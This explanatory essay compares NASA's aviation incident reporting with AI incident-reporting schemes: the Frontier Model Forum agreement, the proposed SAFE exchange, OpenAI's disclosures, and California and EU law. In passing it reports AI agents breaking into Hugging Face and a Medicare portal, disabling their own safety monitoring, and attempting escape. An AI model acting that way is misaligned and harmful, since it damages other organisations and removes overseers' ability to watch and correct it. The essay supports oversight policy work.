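Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the FAA will notice and impose a suspension costing $15,000 in lost pay. If filing a report averts the suspension, it is worth $1,500 to the pilot for perhaps an hour's work, even if nobody reads the report. Filing reduces the pilot's legal risk, whereas someone who reports a flaw to a software company usually takes on legal risk.

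### More reports, about as many alerts

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports in 50 years. When a report describes a fixable hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA staff alert the organization responsible. The table gives monthly averages calculated from NASA's totals.

| Period | Reports a month | Alerts a month | Reports per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter, 1976 | 488 | 43 | 11 |
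| 2014 to 2023 | about 7,700 | 13 | about 600 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | 246 |

Participation has risen about 18-fold since 1976, but NASA sends no more alerts than it did then. Early reporters may have reported the hazards that had built up before the program began, as the first participants in a new bug bounty do with old bugs. Pilots also have a reason to report any mistake that might get them into trouble, even if no one can learn from it. To handle the volume, NASA classifies every report briefly and analyzes only some in full.

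The alerts lead to action. In the first quarter, the FAA and others replied to 108 of the 130 alerts and were acting on 70. Few of the platforms in earlier sections have comparable evidence of action. NASA also credits the reports with "considerable" input to a 1981 rule that keeps pilots from distracting one another at critical moments, although it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

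NASA puts a selection of reports, with names removed, in a public database and publishes a monthly newsletter, so pilots who have never filed a report can still learn from those who have.

### Copies that did worse

NASA runs a similar system for US railroads, and its anniversary article cites this as a sign of the aviation system's success. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a comparison of reporting in nine industries, gives a less favorable assessment of the rail program. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA ran both systems, so trust in the operator was not enough to bring most railroads in. One difference is that pilots can file reports without their airline's permission, whereas the rail program needed companies to sign up.

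Voluntary incident reporting also has few participants in US health care. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a CSET study, found that 103 providers had registered in a federal program for voluntary reports of patient safety incidents, while the country has 6,129 hospitals. The agency that runs the program warns that its data can't show how common any type of incident is.

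In cybersecurity, companies in the same industry often belong to an information-sharing center, which collects and circulates members' reports of attacks. The risk is that most members read these reports but few contribute. The low reporting rate in the survey that Gordon and colleagues cited is consistent with this, although some respondents may not have belonged to a center. Dixon and Frase describe later surveys in which a growing number of organizations used shared threat information, while it remained unclear what they could legally pass on. Reading carries little of that legal risk, so even members who want to help would lean toward reading over contributing.

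Congress eventually stopped relying on voluntary reporting for the most important companies. A 2022 law directed CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Leading AI developers already have a confidential channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up information sharing. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after lawyers had worked out how companies could share without breaking antitrust law or giving away trade secrets.

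According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or tamper with models
- "capabilities of concern," such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to act autonomously

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. A group of six that meets repeatedly has some advantages over a large, open one, since the other five will soon notice a member that receives information but shares none. A company also risks fairly little by sharing a jailbreak. Jailbreaks often work on competitors' models too, so sharing one needn't suggest that the company has been careless.

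A company's own accidents are harder to share, and the agreement has no category for them. If an agent escapes from a test, its developer could describe the agent's capabilities without mentioning that the test was badly isolated.

Outsiders have little information for judging the agreement. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described how it was implemented and used as unclear. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and had used the channel to develop guidance and test data on dangerous prompts. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) added in May that the sharing had led to "concrete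 safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither Forum document specifies how many items members shared, which companies contributed or what anyone fixed.

Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of reports in each of its three categories without helping them. NASA publishes how many reports it gets each month from pilots, mechanics and flight attendants without exposing any of them.

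### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026, a much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a second channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance had formed about a week earlier and included more than 120 organizations. SAFE would collect incidents and near misses involving AI agents, look for recurring causes and recommend defenses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which cites NASA's system as a model.

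Members would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't be there. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the agent's logs. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
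|---|---|
| Tell affected organizations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

The fourth step departs from the aviation model. NASA's reporters never have to go public and gain protection from punishment, while a SAFE member would have to publish and would get no formal safe harbor. The draft softens this duty by making publication subject to legal and other constraints, and a cautious company's lawyers could probably find one that applies in most cases.

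An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback." That is weak evidence, because supporting a draft requires almost nothing of a company. CVE's early board and the developers who commented on FLARE-AI's prototype gave those projects similar support.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the alliance when it published the proposal, and neither was Google at the alliance's launch, according to Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*. All three belong to the Forum, so the developers of the strongest models share information in one group while many of the companies that build on or defend against those models are planning another. SAFE could still get reports about absent developers from their victims. Hugging Face helped write the draft weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems, and it could presumably report a similar attack even if the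 developer of the attacking agents had not joined.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, raises a different problem in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in what it publishes, whereas the participating organizations would run SAFE themselves and governments could only observe. Accascina wants reports to be confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the affected company can review. Otherwise, developers outside the group would keep repeating mistakes that its members already understand.

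In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, with no start date. SAFE had a governance structure, deadlines and more than 120 supporters, but no reports.

### What OpenAI published on its own

While others discussed confidential channels, OpenAI began publishing reports of its agents' misbehavior under its own name. In September it announced a framework for reporting misalignment and described six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

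Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in at its company on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July, according to Justin Philip Flores's comment on Accascina's article. That is three business days, within the four that SAFE would allow for a confidential report. But OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face already knew and could have disclosed the break-in first.

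Disclosure took much longer in another case, between two and four months. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Part of the delay may have come before OpenAI noticed the breach, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened that part. SAFE's draft requires members to keep logs, but logs help a company notice a breach only if it searches them.

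One company's public disclosure can prompt another to examine its own logs. Flores writes that Anthropic did this only after OpenAI's announcement. If so, the announcement prompted a review that the private agreement between the two companies had not, although it was never clear that the agreement was meant for accidents like these.

The 19 cases contain more usable detail than anything the Forum has published about its members' exchanges. In October, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). But OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when, so outsiders can't tell whether the 19 are nearly all of its serious incidents or a small share. A company that publishes 19 cases can also look worse than a competitor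 that publishes none, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to want a law that binds its competitors too.

### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California's SB 53 and Article 73 of the EU AI Act both require some companies to report some incidents.

| | SB 53 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most capable models | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, including violations of rights |
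| To whom | State emergency office | National regulators |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 covers more kinds of harm than SB 53, including violations of rights, such as discrimination, as well as physical harm. Whether Article 73 applies depends on how people use a system, whereas whether SB 53 applies depends on how capable the model is. Wei and Heim note that a company may file an incomplete report under Article 73 and add its findings later. That seems sensible for AI, because working out why an agent did something can take weeks.

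The Hugging Face case, which fell below California's threshold, also exposed a gap in the EU. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another. A regulator can therefore receive a report on time while other developers remain exposed to the same failure. Mengesha and colleagues describe existing reporting duties as narrow and fragmented, with most of the world's AI use outside any reporting scheme as of May 2026.

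A reporting law is weak evidence that anyone reports incidents. Published records are better evidence, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates reporting arrangements partly on whether officials have published records of actual incidents they received or handled since 2024.

### Near misses and the reach of a mandate

Breaking into another company is clearly an incident, but near misses are more common and easier to hide. Flores gives the example of ROME, an Alibaba agent whose escape attempt set off a cloud firewall. The team first took it for an ordinary security problem, then mentioned it briefly in a long technical paper, and the press didn't notice for months.

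In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher, argues that AI should copy aviation's voluntary reporting system because reports of near misses also show how someone prevented a serious incident, which media reports seldom show.

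GovAI wants governments to make near-miss reports mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping them voluntary, because a broad duty could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to comply with the duty, but the concern about volume is real. If ten developers each had two harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each incident, they would file 6,000 near-miss reports a year. At six hours per report, reviewing them would take about 20 full-time staff.

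There is strong evidence that mandates bring in more reports, though the usual figures exaggerate the effect. Dixon and Frase compare two systems covering hospitals in New York State over roughly the same years. The mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, and the voluntary one recorded 176. But the voluntary system was meant for events involving death or severe harm, so different definitions explain some of the 63-fold gap. Dixon and Frase also report that US regulators investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes in under two years after ordering manufacturers to report them. This comparison also exaggerates the effect, because investigating a crash takes much more work than recording one, and more of these cars were on the road by then.

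Some mandates also seem to have changed what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a study that found identity-theft complaints fell by about 10 percent on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent in the states that closed this loophole. The wording of a reporting threshold can therefore matter as much as the existence of a duty to report, as the Hugging Face case also suggests.

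A mandate could plausibly displace voluntary reports, though none of the evidence above shows what effect it has. Wei and Heim cite research in which employees became more afraid to use their organization's reporting system when the law required reports to be passed to the government with names attached. An engineer who knows that an internal note could reach a regulator may decide not to write it. The Forum warns that companies may also share less with each other if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report.

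Aviation has had both mandatory and voluntary reporting for decades. Airlines must report certain accidents to the authorities, while pilots voluntarily report lesser events to NASA under an immunity rule that excludes accidents and crimes. The two systems therefore cover mostly different events, and different bodies run them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that EU aviation law goes further by combining mandatory and voluntary reports with protection for the reporter, and suggests a similar approach for Article 73.

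Dixon and Frase propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports under a common standard, with an independent body to investigate the worst cases. Wei and Heim reach a similar view but warn that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment well. On this evidence, requiring companies to report serious incidents is unlikely to stop them from voluntarily reporting smaller ones if a separate body receives the voluntary reports and can't pass on names. If the same regulator collects both, companies may hold back voluntary reports, as pilots did when the FAA ran its own reporting program in 1975.

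### Whether AI companies could have a pilot's immunity

Flores doubts that SAFE can work like the aviation system, because pilots report incidents in exchange for immunity, and lawmakers would be unlikely to offer that to AI companies after a summer in which agents escaped. Air traffic controllers can also see an aircraft without the pilot's help, while the public learned of most AI incidents only when a company chose to disclose them.

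The first part of the objection overstates how much immunity pilots get. An equivalent for AI would waive a regulator's fine if a company promptly reported an accidental violation that hurt nobody. It would not protect a company whose AI agent hacked a hospital. Such a limited waiver seems politically possible, and GovAI recommends trying safe harbors on a small scale.

Such an offer might be worth little to companies, though. A waiver has value only if the company has broken a rule and might get caught. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI had no missed report for California to forgive. AI companies probably worry less about fines than about lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator can't waive. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from reporting, and having them pay deposits that they would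 get back gradually if they took part in good faith. The deposits would require someone to be able to tell when a company is hiding an incident, which is Flores's second point.

Confidentiality is also harder to provide. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report about a missed radio call, thousands of people could have written it. But anyone who follows the news can identify both companies from a report that a leading developer's agent broke into a company that hosts AI models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes replacing narrative text with categories broad enough to contain many reports each. With so few leading developers, the categories would have to be very broad, and the lesson is often in the narrative they would replace.

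Protecting people may work better than protecting companies. NASA's system gets its reports from individuals, and the rail version struggled to recruit companies. An AI engineer would be in a position closer to a pilot's if they could report a near miss to a neutral public body without needing their employer's consent or fearing dismissal. Wei and Heim point out that labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs and that the AI industry has almost no unions, so the protection would have to come from law.

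Early access to findings is another incentive. According to Wei and Heim, companies cooperate with US accident investigators partly because participants see the findings early. SAFE could likewise reward contributors by giving them its detailed analysis first, then publish the general lessons soon afterwards.

Accascina made a more modest claim in reply to Flores, that SAFE would at least offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all." Even an incomplete record can help companies learn, because one report can be valuable when a hundred others are missing. In 1974, a single warning to TWA's pilots might have saved Flight 514. But a record with few contributors can mislead anyone using it to measure risk, as the hospital program's operators acknowledge. If only the most careful companies report, they will appear to have the most accidents. A common record could even do harm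 if lawmakers took a long membership list as a reason not to require reports, so SAFE would need to publish from the start how many members had filed one.
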